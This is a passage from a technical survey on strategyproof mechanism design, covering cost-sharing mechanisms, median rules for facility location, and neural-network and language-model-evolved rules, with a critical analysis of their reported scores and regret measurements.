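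To complete the price list, the first person can keep paying 0.72 in any pair, with the partner paying 0.28, and the other two can split the cost equally if left together. These prices are cross-monotonic. Direct calculation gives an average of 1.32 people served, compared with 1.14 under equal sharing, and hardly any list can do better.

The effect is larger when nobody can be excluded from the project and everyone must agree to it. With five people and peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, Wang and colleagues found that the best fixed shares raised the expected number served from 0.373 to 1.426 and expected welfare from 0.199 to 0.591.

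The 2020 paper shows the training results for excludable projects only as graphs. *Mechanism design for public projects via three machine learning based approaches* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the final scores. The table shows the expected number of people served, with a column for each mechanism that the network copied before training. The figures for untrained equal sharing are calculated directly from the prior.

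| People | Equal sharing, untrained | Trained from equal shares | Trained from one offer each | Trained from myopic shares | Trained from random shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 8.26 | 8.26 | 8.60 | 8.25 | 8.26 |

With three people, training that started from equal shares closed most of the gap to the best attainable result. With five people, the best network started from random shares and served 28% more people than equal sharing did. The network that started from myopic shares served fewer people while training corrected its invalid prices, then improved.

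With ten people, training alone gave almost no improvement over equal sharing. The network that started from equal shares ended where it began, and the one that started from random shares caught up with equal sharing and then stopped improving. Only the network that copied the one-offer rule beat equal sharing, by about 4%. Wang and colleagues note that its curve looks flat and that it was improving only very slowly, so nearly all of its advantage came from the hand-designed rule.

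Guo and colleagues report higher scores for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with 1.58, 3.70 and 8.88 for three, five and ten people. The program raises one person's price at a time, observes only whether that person accepts, and receives a reward once the group agrees to cover the cost.

These scores are hard to rely on, because some entries in the same table cannot be right for the stated prior. In the table, ordinary equal sharing serves an average of 0.52 people out of three. But at least two of the three have high values half the time, and equal sharing then almost always serves at least two, so the true average must be about 1 or more. The score of 1.58 is also well above 1.32, which is roughly the most that any choice of shares can achieve with three people. The comparison would need to be rerun before it can count as evidence for reinforcement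 learning.

### Why welfare hardly moved

Serving more people may add little welfare, because the extra people tend to be those who value the project least. For example, the list that sets one person's share at 0.72 serves 16% more people than equal sharing, but by direct calculation it raises expected welfare only from about 0.45 to 0.46.

Wang and colleagues tested welfare on a prior with peaks at 0.2 and 0.6. With three people, the network that copied the one-offer rule did best, but the possible gain over equal sharing was tiny. Equal sharing's expected welfare works out at about 0.183, and the best shares reach about 0.187.

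With five people, no mechanism tested beat equal sharing. Before training, equal shares scored 0.7897, myopic shares 0.7719 and the one-offer rule 0.7517. Even a network with random settings scored 0.7648, perhaps because small random numbers become nearly equal shares after the softmax step. Training barely changed the score of the network that started from equal shares.

Wang's thesis concludes that there was "little room for improvement". That may be true, but a flat training curve is weak evidence for it, since the network could also have been stuck. On this prior, equal sharing has an average social cost of about 1.22, compared with about 1.00 for the first-best. It is unclear how much of this sizeable loss a truthful mechanism could avoid. Guo and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.1112 on welfare, but this doesn't help because it is higher than the first-best welfare of about 1.02.

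They also report that reinforcement learning raised welfare for five people to 0.9396, compared with 0.8205 for equal sharing. If correct, this would overturn the earlier result. But the scores they list for the 2020 method are the same as its scores before training. For three people, they report 0.2589 for reinforcement learning and 0.2711 for another network method, although no cost shares can achieve much more than 0.19.

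### All-or-nothing values

Equal sharing can serve far fewer people than another simple rule. Suppose each person values the project at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Equal sharing then splits the cost among those who value it at 1 and excludes everyone else, so it serves half the group on average.

Wang and colleagues compare this with a rule that gives people, one at a time in a fixed order, the choice to pay the entire cost or be excluded. Once one person accepts, everyone later in the order is served for free. Wang and colleagues calculate that the rule excludes two people on average and so serves n − 2 of a group of n.

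That count is one too high. It takes about two requests on average to find someone who will pay, but that person gets the project, so only those who refuse miss out. The expected number of refusals is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the rule serves n − 1 + 1/2ⁿ people on average. For a group of ten, that is almost exactly nine, compared with five under equal sharing.

With five people, the rule turns away an average of 0.97 of them. The evolutionary search for short release delays used the same prior and could have found this rule, but the lowest total delay it reached was 1.146.

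A figure of two would be right for a slightly different prior. Wang and colleagues point out that their model strictly requires continuous values, so the example needs smoothing. If the high values fell just short of 1, nobody would pay the whole cost. The mechanism could then set a price of 0.95 for the first person and 0.05 for the next, and let the rest in free. It would need two people to accept, and in a large group it would turn away about two others before that happened.

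The two rules achieve the same welfare. Both serve everyone who values the project at 1 and build it only if there is at least one such person, so both achieve the first-best welfare, which is about 4 for a group of ten. The extra people served under the fixed order value the project at 0, so serving them neither raises welfare nor lowers the social cost.

Equal sharing charges everyone with a high value the same amount, while the fixed order charges one person 1 for something worth 1, so that person gains nothing and the others get it free. In a group of ten, the first person in the order pays half the time and the last pays about once in a thousand times.

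### What the network knows in advance

The comparison favors the network, because the test values come from the same prior it learned from. Equal sharing uses no information about values and would set the same shares for any group.

An organiser with good records from past projects may be entitled to that advantage, but a wrong prior can turn it into a loss. Suppose the designer expects the peaks at 0.15 and 0.85 and asks one of three people for 0.72, but values are actually uniform. The expected number served is then about 1.09, which is 21% fewer than the 1.39 under equal sharing. If the prior had been right, the same shares would have served 16% more people than equal sharing. The theorem for three people guarantees that no shares can beat equal ones when values are uniform.

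A wrong prior would not give anyone a reason to lie, but the unequal shares weaken the worst-case guarantee. For three people, equal sharing keeps the social cost within 1.83 times the optimum, while under the list with a share of 0.72 the social cost can reach 2.22 times the optimum.

In one of the 2020 experiments, the values followed a beta distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1, but Wang and colleagues used a similar, simpler distribution as the prior when calculating gradients. Networks that began with equal or random shares got stuck, while those that began by copying the one-offer or myopic rule went on to find better mechanisms.

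In the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues took this result as a sign that a prior need not be fully accurate to be useful. They left that remark out of the introduction to the 2021 conference version. The experiment supports only a narrow form of the claim, because the designer knew the true distribution and chose a close substitute to make training easier. None of the reported experiments trained a network on one prior and tested it on people whose values followed a substantially different one.

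## Median rules as the benchmark for choosing a location

Suppose a council plans to build a library on a straight street 10 km long. Each resident reports their ideal location, and the council picks a site. Nobody pays. Residents want the library near their own ideal location, and the council wants the average distance between the library and these locations to be small. Researchers have trained neural networks to make this kind of choice, and they use the family of median rules from Moulin's 1980 paper as a benchmark.

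Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes point out in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* that payments are sometimes impossible or unethical, for example in decisions about a public good. Without payments, some obvious rules are easy to manipulate. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tara live at 1, 2 and 9 km, and each wants the library as close to home as possible. If the council builds at the average of their reported locations, truthful reports put the library at 4 km. Tara can move it closer to her home, to 4.33 km, by reporting 10 km, and Rosa can move it closer to hers, to 3.67 km, by reporting 0 km.

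### Single-peaked preferences

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when people may rank the outcomes in any order, a deterministic rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if it always follows one person's wishes.

On a street, however, some rankings make no sense. A preference is single-peaked if the person has one ideal point and likes a site less the further it is from that point in either direction. If Rosa's preference is single-peaked and her ideal point is 1, she must prefer a library at 3 to one at 6.

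Without this restriction, a majority vote may have no clear winner. For example, sites A, B and C might lie in that order along a street, with one resident ranking them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every site loses to some other. The third resident ranks the middle site last, which no single-peaked preference allows. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of people, the median ideal point beats every other site in a majority vote. For example, the people whose ideal points are at the median or to its right form a majority, and they all prefer the median to any site on its left.

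### Why the median works

The median of the three reports is 2. Tara wants the library further right, but reporting any point beyond 2 doesn't change the median, and reporting a point to the left of 2 can only move it further from her. The same applies to Rosa in the other direction, and Sam already has his ideal site. The median is therefore strategyproof.

The median also minimises the total distance. We can show this by pairing the leftmost resident with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Each pair's distances to the library add up to at least the gap between the two residents, and to exactly that gap if the library lies between them. The median lies between the members of every pair. If one person is left over in the middle, the median is that person's ideal point, so their distance is zero. For Rosa, Sam and Tara, the total is 8 km, the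 gap between Rosa and Tara.

With an even number of people, any point between the two middle reports minimizes total distance, and a rule that always picks the left of those two reports is strategyproof. So for a single facility on a line, unlike in cost sharing, strategyproofness does not require accepting a worse outcome.

### Moulin's formula

A council might still prefer another rule, perhaps to keep the library near the centre or to give some residents more say. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, set out to find all the strategyproof rules that ask people only for their ideal points. They are the generalised median rules, which have the form

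f(x₁, …, xₙ) = min over all groups S of max{largest report in S, a_S}.

The designer fixes a number a_S in advance for each of the 2ⁿ groups, including the empty group, for which the maximum is just a_∅. These numbers may not rise when more people join the group. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that a_S is where the facility goes if everyone in S reports the left end of the street and everyone else reports the right end.

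Suppose only Rosa and Sam vote, and the council sets a_S at 10 for the empty group, 3 for Rosa alone, 6 for Sam alone and 0 for both. If Rosa reports 2 and Sam reports 8, the four maxima are 10, 3, 8 and 8, so the library goes at the smallest, 3. If they swap reports, the maxima are 10, 8, 6 and 8, so the library goes at 6. The library is closer to Rosa's report in both cases, so she has more influence.

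No coalition can manipulate such a rule. Let v be the site under honest reports, and suppose a coalition misreports without any member losing.

- If the library moves left, every member's ideal point must be to the left of v, because anyone else would lose. For every group S, the maximum was at least v, and the number that reached v was not a coalition member's report. That number is still there after the lie, so every maximum is still at least v, and the library cannot have moved left.
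- If the library moves right, every member's ideal point must be to the right of v. Some group had a maximum of exactly v, so it contains no coalition members. Its maximum has not changed, and the library cannot have moved right.

The rules are therefore group-strategyproof. The converse, that no other strategyproof rules exist, is harder to prove and depends on certain conditions. Weymark shows that a strategyproof rule depends only on ideal points exactly when its possible sites form an interval. He also notes that if people care only about distance, some additional strategyproof rules exist, with jumps in where they put the facility. These additional rules matter little for comparisons based on distance. Golowich and colleagues state the theorem for unanimous rules, which choose a point whenever everyone reports it, and a rule that is not unanimous can do infinitely worse than the optimum.

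### Phantom voters

If the rule must treat everyone alike, a_S can depend only on the number of people in S. The rule is then much simpler to describe. The council adds some fixed ballots to the real ones and takes the median of them all. Border and Jordan interpreted these fixed ballots as the votes of "phantom" voters. With n real voters, n + 1 phantoms are enough to describe every such rule. If the rule must also never choose a site when another would suit everyone better, n − 1 are enough.

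With three voters, the council therefore needs two phantoms. The table shows where the library goes when Rosa, Sam and Tara report 1, 2 and 9.

| Phantom ballots | All ballots in order | Library |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 1, **2**, 9, 10 | 2 |
| 4 and 6 | 1, 2, **4**, 6, 9 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 1, 2, **5**, 5, 9 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, **1**, 2, 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 1, 2, **9**, 10, 10 | 9 |

Phantoms at opposite ends cancel out, so the rule picks the ordinary median. With phantoms at 4 and 6, the library is placed outside the stretch between them only if all three residents live on the same side of it. In this example, these phantoms raise the average distance from 2.67 km to 3.33 km. With both phantoms at 5, the library is placed at 5 unless all three residents live on the same side of 5, in which case it is placed where the nearest of them lives.

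These rules differ from the Moulin mechanisms used in cost sharing in most other respects.

| | Moulin mechanisms | Generalised median rules |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Prices that cover the cost | None |
| Outcome | Who is served and what each pays | A point on a line for each facility |
| What the designer chooses | A cross-monotonic price list | The numbers a_S, or the phantom ballots |
| Incentive property | Group-strategyproof | Group-strategyproof for one facility, strategyproof for several |
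| Meaning of "social cost" | Cost incurred plus value lost by those not served | Average distance to the nearest facility |

### The standard comparison rules

Researchers usually compare a new location rule with several simple ones. A percentile rule puts each facility at a fixed rank among the reports, as the median does. A dictatorial rule puts each facility at a particular person's ideal point, and a constant rule ignores the reports altogether. All three belong to Moulin's family. Random dictatorship draws one person at random and builds at that person's ideal point. Researchers also compare the new rule with the non-strategyproof optimum, the best location if everyone's ideal point were known.

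*Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) lists worst-case ratios for most of these rules. The ratio is a rule's total distance divided by the smallest possible total for the same people. The last column below is a separate calculation for five people whose ideal points are independent and uniform on a street of length 1.

| Rule for one facility | Worst-case ratio | Expected average distance, five people |
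|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.200 |
| Random dictatorship | 2 − 2/n | 0.267 |
| Dictatorial | n − 1 | 0.267 |
| Constant, at the midpoint | Unbounded | 0.250 |
| Non-strategyproof optimum | 1 | 0.200 |

The dictatorial rule does worst when the dictator lives at one end of the street and everyone else lives at the other. Then n − 1 people have to travel, whereas only the dictator would travel if the facility were built at the other end. Random dictatorship usually picks someone from the larger group, which keeps its ratio below 2. The constant rule has no guarantee, because everyone might live together at some other point, making the optimal distance zero. Yet with five uniformly distributed people, its total distance is lower on average than that of either kind of dictatorship.

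The constant rule shows how well a designer could do from the prior alone, so a learned rule that only matches it gains nothing from asking people where they want the facility. A dictatorial rule shows how much one person's location reveals about the others'. The best percentile rule is a more demanding test. It is simple and strategyproof and treats everyone alike, so there is little reason to use a network that cannot beat it.

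Random dictatorship is a weak benchmark on a line, where the median is available. It is more useful on networks with loops, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that its 2 − 2/n guarantee holds on general networks too. The non-strategyproof optimum limits how much a rule can improve. If a strategyproof rule comes within 5% of it, no other rule can be more than 5% better, but a large gap may be partly unavoidable.

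### Why several facilities are harder

Suppose the council builds two libraries and each resident uses the nearer one. Dividing residents into two groups to minimize total distance, then building at the median of each group, is no longer strategyproof. For example, let Rosa, Sam and Tara live at 0, 4 and 9, and let a library shared by two people be built at the reported location of the one on the left. Rosa and Sam are closest together, so they share a library at 0 and Sam travels 4 km. If Sam reports 5, he appears closer to Tara, and the rule builds their shared library at 5, which is 1 km from his home.

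A safe alternative is to choose each site with its own generalised median rule. Suppose Sam could lie to bring some library closer to him than his nearest library under honest reports. That library would also be closer to him than its own honest site, so he could have manipulated the rule for that library alone, which a generalised median rule prevents. Coalitions can still succeed. If one library always goes at Rosa's home and the other at the median, Rosa can misreport to move the second library towards a friend without making herself worse off.

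Some strategyproof rules for two facilities are not combinations of one-facility rules. *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2012) describes a rule that places one facility at the location of a person chosen in advance, then calculates the second site from that person's distances to the two ends of the group. Under a generalised median rule, the second site would be someone's report or a point fixed in advance, but here it need not be either. Golowich and colleagues note that no complete characterisation of strategyproof rules exists for several facilities, only partial results for two.

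The worst cases are also much worse. Under the Two-Extremes rule, which builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports, total travel can be up to n − 2 times the optimum for n residents. Suppose one resident lives at 0 km, 98 live at 0.1 km and one lives at 10 km. The rule builds at 0 and 10 km, so the 98 residents travel 0.1 km each, or 9.8 km in total. Building at 0.1 and 10 km would reduce the total to 0.1 km, which is 98 times less.

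Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better when there are at least five people. The hard part is showing that any such rule with a bounded ratio either is Two-Extremes or has a dictator who always gets a library at their own location. The rest follows from the same example, with any dictator at 0, because both kinds of rule then put a library at 0. If the other library is to the left of 0.2, the resident at 10 travels more than 9.8 km. If it is at 0.2 or beyond, the 98 residents each travel 0.1 km, for a total of 9.8 km.

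Two-Extremes is also the only deterministic, strategyproof rule that has a bounded ratio and treats everyone alike. Building at the second and fourth of five reports, for example, does not give a bounded ratio. If four people live at one end of the street and one lives at the other, both libraries go to the four, although one library at each end would reduce everyone's distance to zero.

With three or more facilities, Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a bounded ratio, even when there is only one more person than facilities. Suppose four residents live at 0, 0.1, 5 and 10 km along a road and the council builds three libraries. The best plan has the first two residents share a library, for a total distance of 0.1 km. A rule that builds at the first, second and fourth reports makes the resident at 5 km travel 4.9 km, which is 49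 times as far. The ratio grows without limit as the first two residents move closer together. Building at the first, third and fourth reports fails in the same way when the two close neighbours are at the other end of the road, and a rule that has the closest pair share a library gives residents a reason to lie as Sam did.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The deterministic limits still stand. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) notes that the ratio for two facilities must grow in proportion to n even if lying can reduce a person's distance by up to a constant factor.

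Randomised rules have improved considerably. They are strategyproof in expectation: no one can reduce their expected distance by lying, although a lie may help in some draws. Since 2010, the best rule for two facilities had been the Proportional mechanism, which picks one person at random and then a second with probability proportional to their distance from the first. Its expected total distance is at most four times the optimum. In the example with 100 residents, it is about 2.9 times the optimum, compared with 98 times for Two-Extremes.

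*Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, August 2026) lowered the guarantee to 11/3. Ma and Peng run the Proportional mechanism with probability 2/3 and otherwise draw a pair of people with probability proportional to the distance between them. Each method alone has a worst-case ratio of 4, but on different inputs. They also proved that no randomised strategyproof rule can have a ratio below about 1.207. Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, independently studied the same mixture and found that the best proportions give a ratio of 3.519 on a line.

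Two papers from the same month gave the first three-facility guarantees that do not depend on the number of people. Jia's rule picks three people with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between them. For the residents at 0, 0.1, 5 and 10, it leaves the first two sharing a library 97% of the time, and the expected total distance is about 2.4 times the optimum. In *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) choose the first person uniformly at random and then use the gaps to choose the other two, which guarantees an expected total distance of at most 8 times the optimum. They credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering the mechanism and proving the results. People can manipulate both rules when there are four or more facilities.

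| Facilities on a line | Best ratio, deterministic rules that treat everyone alike | Best known ratio, randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | n − 2 (for n ≥ 5) | 3.519 |
| 3 | Unbounded | 6 |
| 4 or more | Unbounded | n |

### From the worst case to the average

A worst-case ratio can be a poor guide to which rule a council should use. If a large population is spread evenly along a street of length 1, Two-Extremes builds at the ends, and the average distance is about 1/4. Building at the 25th and 75th percentiles halves that to 1/8, although this rule's worst-case ratio is unbounded. Even with five people, building at the second and fourth reports gives an expected average distance of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for Two-Extremes.

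Golowich and colleagues (2018) minimised the expected average distance under a known prior, citing the poor worst-case results as their reason. Others give the rule a prediction of the best location. In *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025), Chan, Lin and Wang study a rule that places the facility at the predicted point if it lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at the report nearest to it. This is the same as putting all n − 1 phantoms at the prediction. They mainly aim to reduce the longest distance anyone travels, rather than the average, and they still require a guarantee for when the prediction is wrong.

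Choosing a rule for the average case means searching a large family of rules. With ten people and two facilities, a pair of generalised median rules has 2,048 parameters. Golowich and colleagues trained one neural network to set these parameters and another to search for rules outside Moulin's family.

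## Learned location rules scored against the classical ones

Golowich and colleagues trained two networks in 2018 to place facilities on a line of length 1. MoulinNet searches only Moulin's family of generalised median rules, so every rule it learns is strategyproof. RegretNet-nm can represent almost any rule, and training penalises it when people could gain by lying.

### MoulinNet

A generalised median rule needs a number a_S for every group S, and these numbers must not rise when the group grows. MoulinNet calculates them with a small network that takes a group as input. The network computes several linear functions, none of which can rise when someone joins the group, and combines them by taking maxima and minima. The result cannot rise either, so Moulin's condition always holds. The cost-sharing network needed a penalty instead, because its shares also had to add up to the cost.

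For ten people, Moulin's formula takes a minimum over 1,024 groups, but most of them never matter. Among groups with the same rightmost member, the largest has the lowest a_S, so the program can ignore the others. It sorts the reports and checks only ten groups, made up of the leftmost person, the leftmost two, and so on:

f = min over i of max{x₍ᵢ₎, a_Sᵢ},

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the ith report from the left and Sᵢ contains the i leftmost people. For several facilities, MoulinNet uses a separate copy of the network for each.

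Golowich and colleagues also prove that if people's locations are independent, the number of examples needed to learn the family grows only polynomially with the number of people, although the number of parameters grows exponentially.

### RegretNet-nm and the measurement of regret

No one has fully described the strategyproof rules for several facilities, so MoulinNet may miss good ones. RegretNet-nm is an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 40 units. It takes everyone's reports and outputs the sites, adapting an auction method from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2020).

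Training aims for zero regret. For person i, the expected regret is

E[ max over x′ of (i's distance after a truthful report − i's distance after reporting x′) ],

where the average is over locations drawn from the prior. If every set of locations is possible under the prior, zero regret for everyone means that the rule is strategyproof, except perhaps in cases that have probability zero.

A program cannot try every lie, so it estimates regret from a sample. The direct method runs the network once on a truthful report and once for each lie. Golowich and colleagues found a way to use fewer runs during training. They pick five random points and run the network with each as person i's report, keeping the other reports fixed. Each point can serve as the true location with the other four as lies, so five runs give 20 comparisons. The direct method would need 21 runs for the same number. The penalty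 on regret grows during training as long as the estimate stays above zero.

### The 2018 scores

The first test used five people with equal weights and independent, uniform locations. The table gives the average distance on 2,000 test examples.

| Facilities | Best dictatorial rule | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Non-strategyproof optimum | RegretNet-nm's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
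| 1 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0708 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.0609 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0278 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.0236 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 |

Neither network beat the best percentile rule in any row. MoulinNet can represent every percentile rule, so its 10% shortfall with four facilities must come from training. With two and three facilities, RegretNet-nm learned a rule close to the best percentile rule without using Moulin's theorem.

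The networks did better when some people had more weight than others. With nine people and three facilities, Golowich and colleagues gave two people a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 1. RegretNet-nm scored 0.041 and MoulinNet 0.043, against 0.053 for the best dictatorial rule, 0.056 for the best percentile rule and 0.032 for the optimum. A percentile rule cannot favour the two people with a weight of 5 because it ignores who sent each report. A dictatorial rule can put facilities at their homes, but it cannot adjust the third site to where the others live. RegretNet-nm closed more than half of the gap between the best benchmark and the optimum, with a measured regret of 0.0005.

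Results were mixed when people's locations depended on one another. In one test, RegretNet-nm scored 0.0204 and the best percentile rule scored 0.0216. In the other, a dictatorial rule did as well as the network because the three people it followed always lived in three different clusters.

### What a small average regret can hide

Golowich and colleagues call the RegretNet-nm rules "essentially strategy-proof". On a 10 km street, an average regret of 0.0005 is 5 metres, but that average includes many cases in which lying would gain nothing. Dütting and colleagues point out that the chance of a regret of x or more is at most the average divided by x. With an average of 0.0005, someone could therefore save 500 metres by lying in up to 1% of cases.

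Plots of the learned rules show how such cases arise. With everyone else's reports fixed, there is a set of sites where a person can get a facility by choosing what to report. Under a strategyproof rule, reporting truthfully always gets them a facility at the site in that set nearest their home. In one plot for RegretNet-nm with three facilities, a person living at 0.06 could get a facility exactly there by reporting a point between 0.4 and 0.6. MoulinNet's plots showed no such cases.

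The average regret may also be too low. Dütting and colleagues prove a limit on how far true regret can exceed the regret measured on a sample, but their proof assumes that the program finds the best lie in each example. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, the search for that lie can get stuck at a poor local optimum. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) tested RegretNet and three later auction networks and found that several had more regret than reported, particularly with more than one item for sale. Some of the networks' reported revenue may therefore depend on bidders failing to find profitable lies.

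This should be easier to avoid for locations on a line. Each false report is a single number, so a program could test thousands of evenly spaced ones. Golowich and colleagues used 50 false reports per person in their final tests, and the next major study used ten.

### Language models that write location rules

Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, replaced the network with a language model that writes the rule as a short Python program. Their system, LLMMech, repeatedly selects the better programs and generates new ones from them.

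1. The language model writes 16 programs, each with a one-sentence description.
2. The system scores each program on 1,000 sets of locations. The score is the average distance, plus 1 if measured regret exceeds a tolerance. Average distance is never more than 1, so this penalty puts a program behind those that pass.
3. The model receives some of the better programs and writes new ones, either by trying something quite different or by modifying an existing program.
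4. The system keeps the best 16 and repeats the process for 20 generations.

In a second version, LLMMech-e, the model also writes new instructions for itself when the best programs stop improving. A run took an hour or less. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could find.

The next table shows results from a repeat of the 2018 test of five people with equal weights. Thach and colleagues retrained both networks and tested them on new examples.

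| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet, retrained | RegretNet-nm, retrained | LLMMech-e | LLMMech-e's regret | Non-strategyproof optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2004 | 0.2005 | 0.2013 | 0.2004 | 0 | 0.2004 |
| 2 | 0.0840 | 0.1037 | 0.0850 | 0.0837 | 0 | 0.0710 |
| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0403 | 0.0349 | 0.0332 | 0.00017 | 0.0280 |
| 4 | 0.0168 | 0.0169 | 0.0200 | 0.0085 | 0.00070 | 0.0085 |

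With two or three facilities, the evolved programs beat the best percentile rule by less than 1%. With four, they halved the average distance.

The comparison with the networks is less reliable. For two facilities, the retrained MoulinNet scored 0.104, whereas Golowich and colleagues reported 0.084. The percentile rule's score barely changed between the two studies, so different test examples cannot explain the difference. Since MoulinNet can represent that percentile rule, a score 23% worse suggests that training failed. The retrained RegretNet-nm had a regret of 0.0029 for two facilities, about ten times the 2018 figure. Beating these versions therefore does not show that evolved code is better than a well-trained network.

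With unequal weights, evolved programs often had a clearer lead over the classical rules. For two facilities and five people, one of whom had a weight of 5, LLMMech-e scored 0.0524. The best dictatorial rule scored 0.0699, the best percentile rule 0.0812 and MoulinNet 0.0538.

Most of the advantage disappeared in larger groups with equal weights. Thach and colleagues tested 25 people with two to five facilities under four priors. In these 16 settings, LLMMech-e beat the best percentile rule twice, tied five times and lost nine times. Unlike the networks, programs evolved for five people can run on larger groups without changes, but they did not always work well. A program evolved for five people and three facilities scored 0.101 with 25 people, worse than the best percentile rule's 0.074.

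### A test that a manipulable rule can pass

The score for four facilities is suspicious because it equals the non-strategyproof optimum. The averages match to five decimal places, so the program must have chosen an optimal set of sites in essentially every example. Fotakis and Tzamos's result for three or more facilities implies that no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike can do that. The score also equaled the optimum in five of the 12 settings with five equally weighted people and more than one facility, each time with a small positive regret.

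With five people and four libraries, the optimum has the two closest neighbours share a library. Suppose residents live at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 km along a 10 km street, and the rule builds the shared library at the left neighbour's home. The resident at 2 km then travels 1 km. By reporting 2.6 km instead, that resident makes 2.6 and 4 km the closest pair, so the rule builds their shared library at 2.6 km, only 0.6 km from the resident's real home.

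Only reports between 2.5 and 3 help this resident, so a random lie has a 5% chance of working, and ten random lies all fail 60% of the time. For uniform locations, direct calculation gives this rule a true expected regret of 1/256 of the street's length, or about 0.0039. Testing ten random lies per person would detect only about 0.001. The reported 0.00070 is therefore no evidence that a rule is nearly strategyproof. The average in this example is small mainly because four of the five people already have a library at home. With the best lie, the fifth could save almost half of their journey on average.

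The tolerance in LLMMech allows such rules. Thach and colleagues usually set it to the lowest regret that RegretNet-nm reached in training, so a program only had to be about as hard to manipulate as the network. A program under the tolerance incurs no penalty, which pushes the search toward programs that use all the regret allowed.

Thach and colleagues also ran the search with zero tolerance on ten randomly drawn sets of weights between 1 and 5. LLMMech-e still generally beat the classical rules and both networks, so its lead with unequal weights does not depend entirely on the tolerance. With ten people and five facilities, however, average distance fell substantially once they raised the tolerance to somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.0008. They acknowledge that even zero measured regret does not prove that a rule is strategyproof, because the sample is finite.

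### Reading the evolved code

Evolved code has the advantage that a person can read it and try to prove it strategyproof. One published program for two facilities sorts the reports, splits them into a left and a right half, and places one facility at the weighted median of each half. This is the program that scored 0.0524 for five people when one had a weight of 5.

Thach and colleagues say that in this setting the rule always builds at the first and fourth reports and is therefore strategyproof. But in the code, it always builds one facility at the home of the person with the extra weight. If at most one of the other four people lives to the left of that person, the second facility goes to the third of the four, counting from the left. Otherwise it goes to the leftmost of the four. By direct calculation, the coded rule has an expected score of 0.0519, close to the reported score, whereas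 building at the first and fourth reports would score 0.0833.

The language model's rule is still exactly strategyproof in this setting. The heavily weighted person always has a facility at home. Nobody else can gain from moving the second facility to the far side of that home, because the first facility would still be closer. On their own side, they can only push the second facility further away. MoulinNet could not have represented this rule, because it searches generalised median rules, which move their sites gradually as reports change. Here the second facility jumps from one side to the other when the heavily weighted person moves past a neighbour.

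Thach and colleagues show that people can manipulate the same code when more of them have extra weight. Suppose six residents live at 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 km, and the first three have a weight of 5. The program builds at 1 and 12 km. If the resident at 10 km reports 11.2, the report falls in the right half, where its weight makes it the median. The program then builds at 11.2 km, and the resident travels 1.2 km instead of 2.

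The model's descriptions are not a reliable guide to its code. Another program counts each important person five times and builds at fixed ranks in the resulting list, but the model described it as using K-means clustering, which groups nearby points, and building at the centre of each cluster. The program is a weighted percentile rule, which is strategyproof for any fixed weights.

### Exact certificates for rules found by search

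A computer can also check a rule for every possible set of locations. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapted tools for verifying neural networks to auctions trained with the RegretNet method. Rogowski and Dziubiński did something similar for randomised location rules in November 2026, using language models to run the search.

The main example has three residents living on a ring road and one facility to place. Every deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose any site on the ring builds where one particular resident wants, so the total distance can be twice the optimum. Random dictatorship lowers that factor to 4/3. The best earlier rule with a valid proof, due to Reshef Meir, guarantees 5/4. It builds at one of the three homes, choosing each with probability proportional to the length of road between the other two.

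Suppose the ring is 8 km long and the residents live at the 0, 3 and 4 km marks. The best site is at 3 km, where the residents' distances total 4 km. Random dictatorship gives an expected total of 5.33 km. Meir's rule picks the three homes with probabilities 1/8, 4/8 and 3/8, which lowers the expected total to 4.75 km.

The new rule also builds at one of the three homes, but it sets the probabilities in a more complicated way. It divides the possible reports into 23,400 regions, and within each region the probabilities are linear functions of the reports. Its expected total distance is never more than 1.10747 times the optimum.

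### How the certificates work

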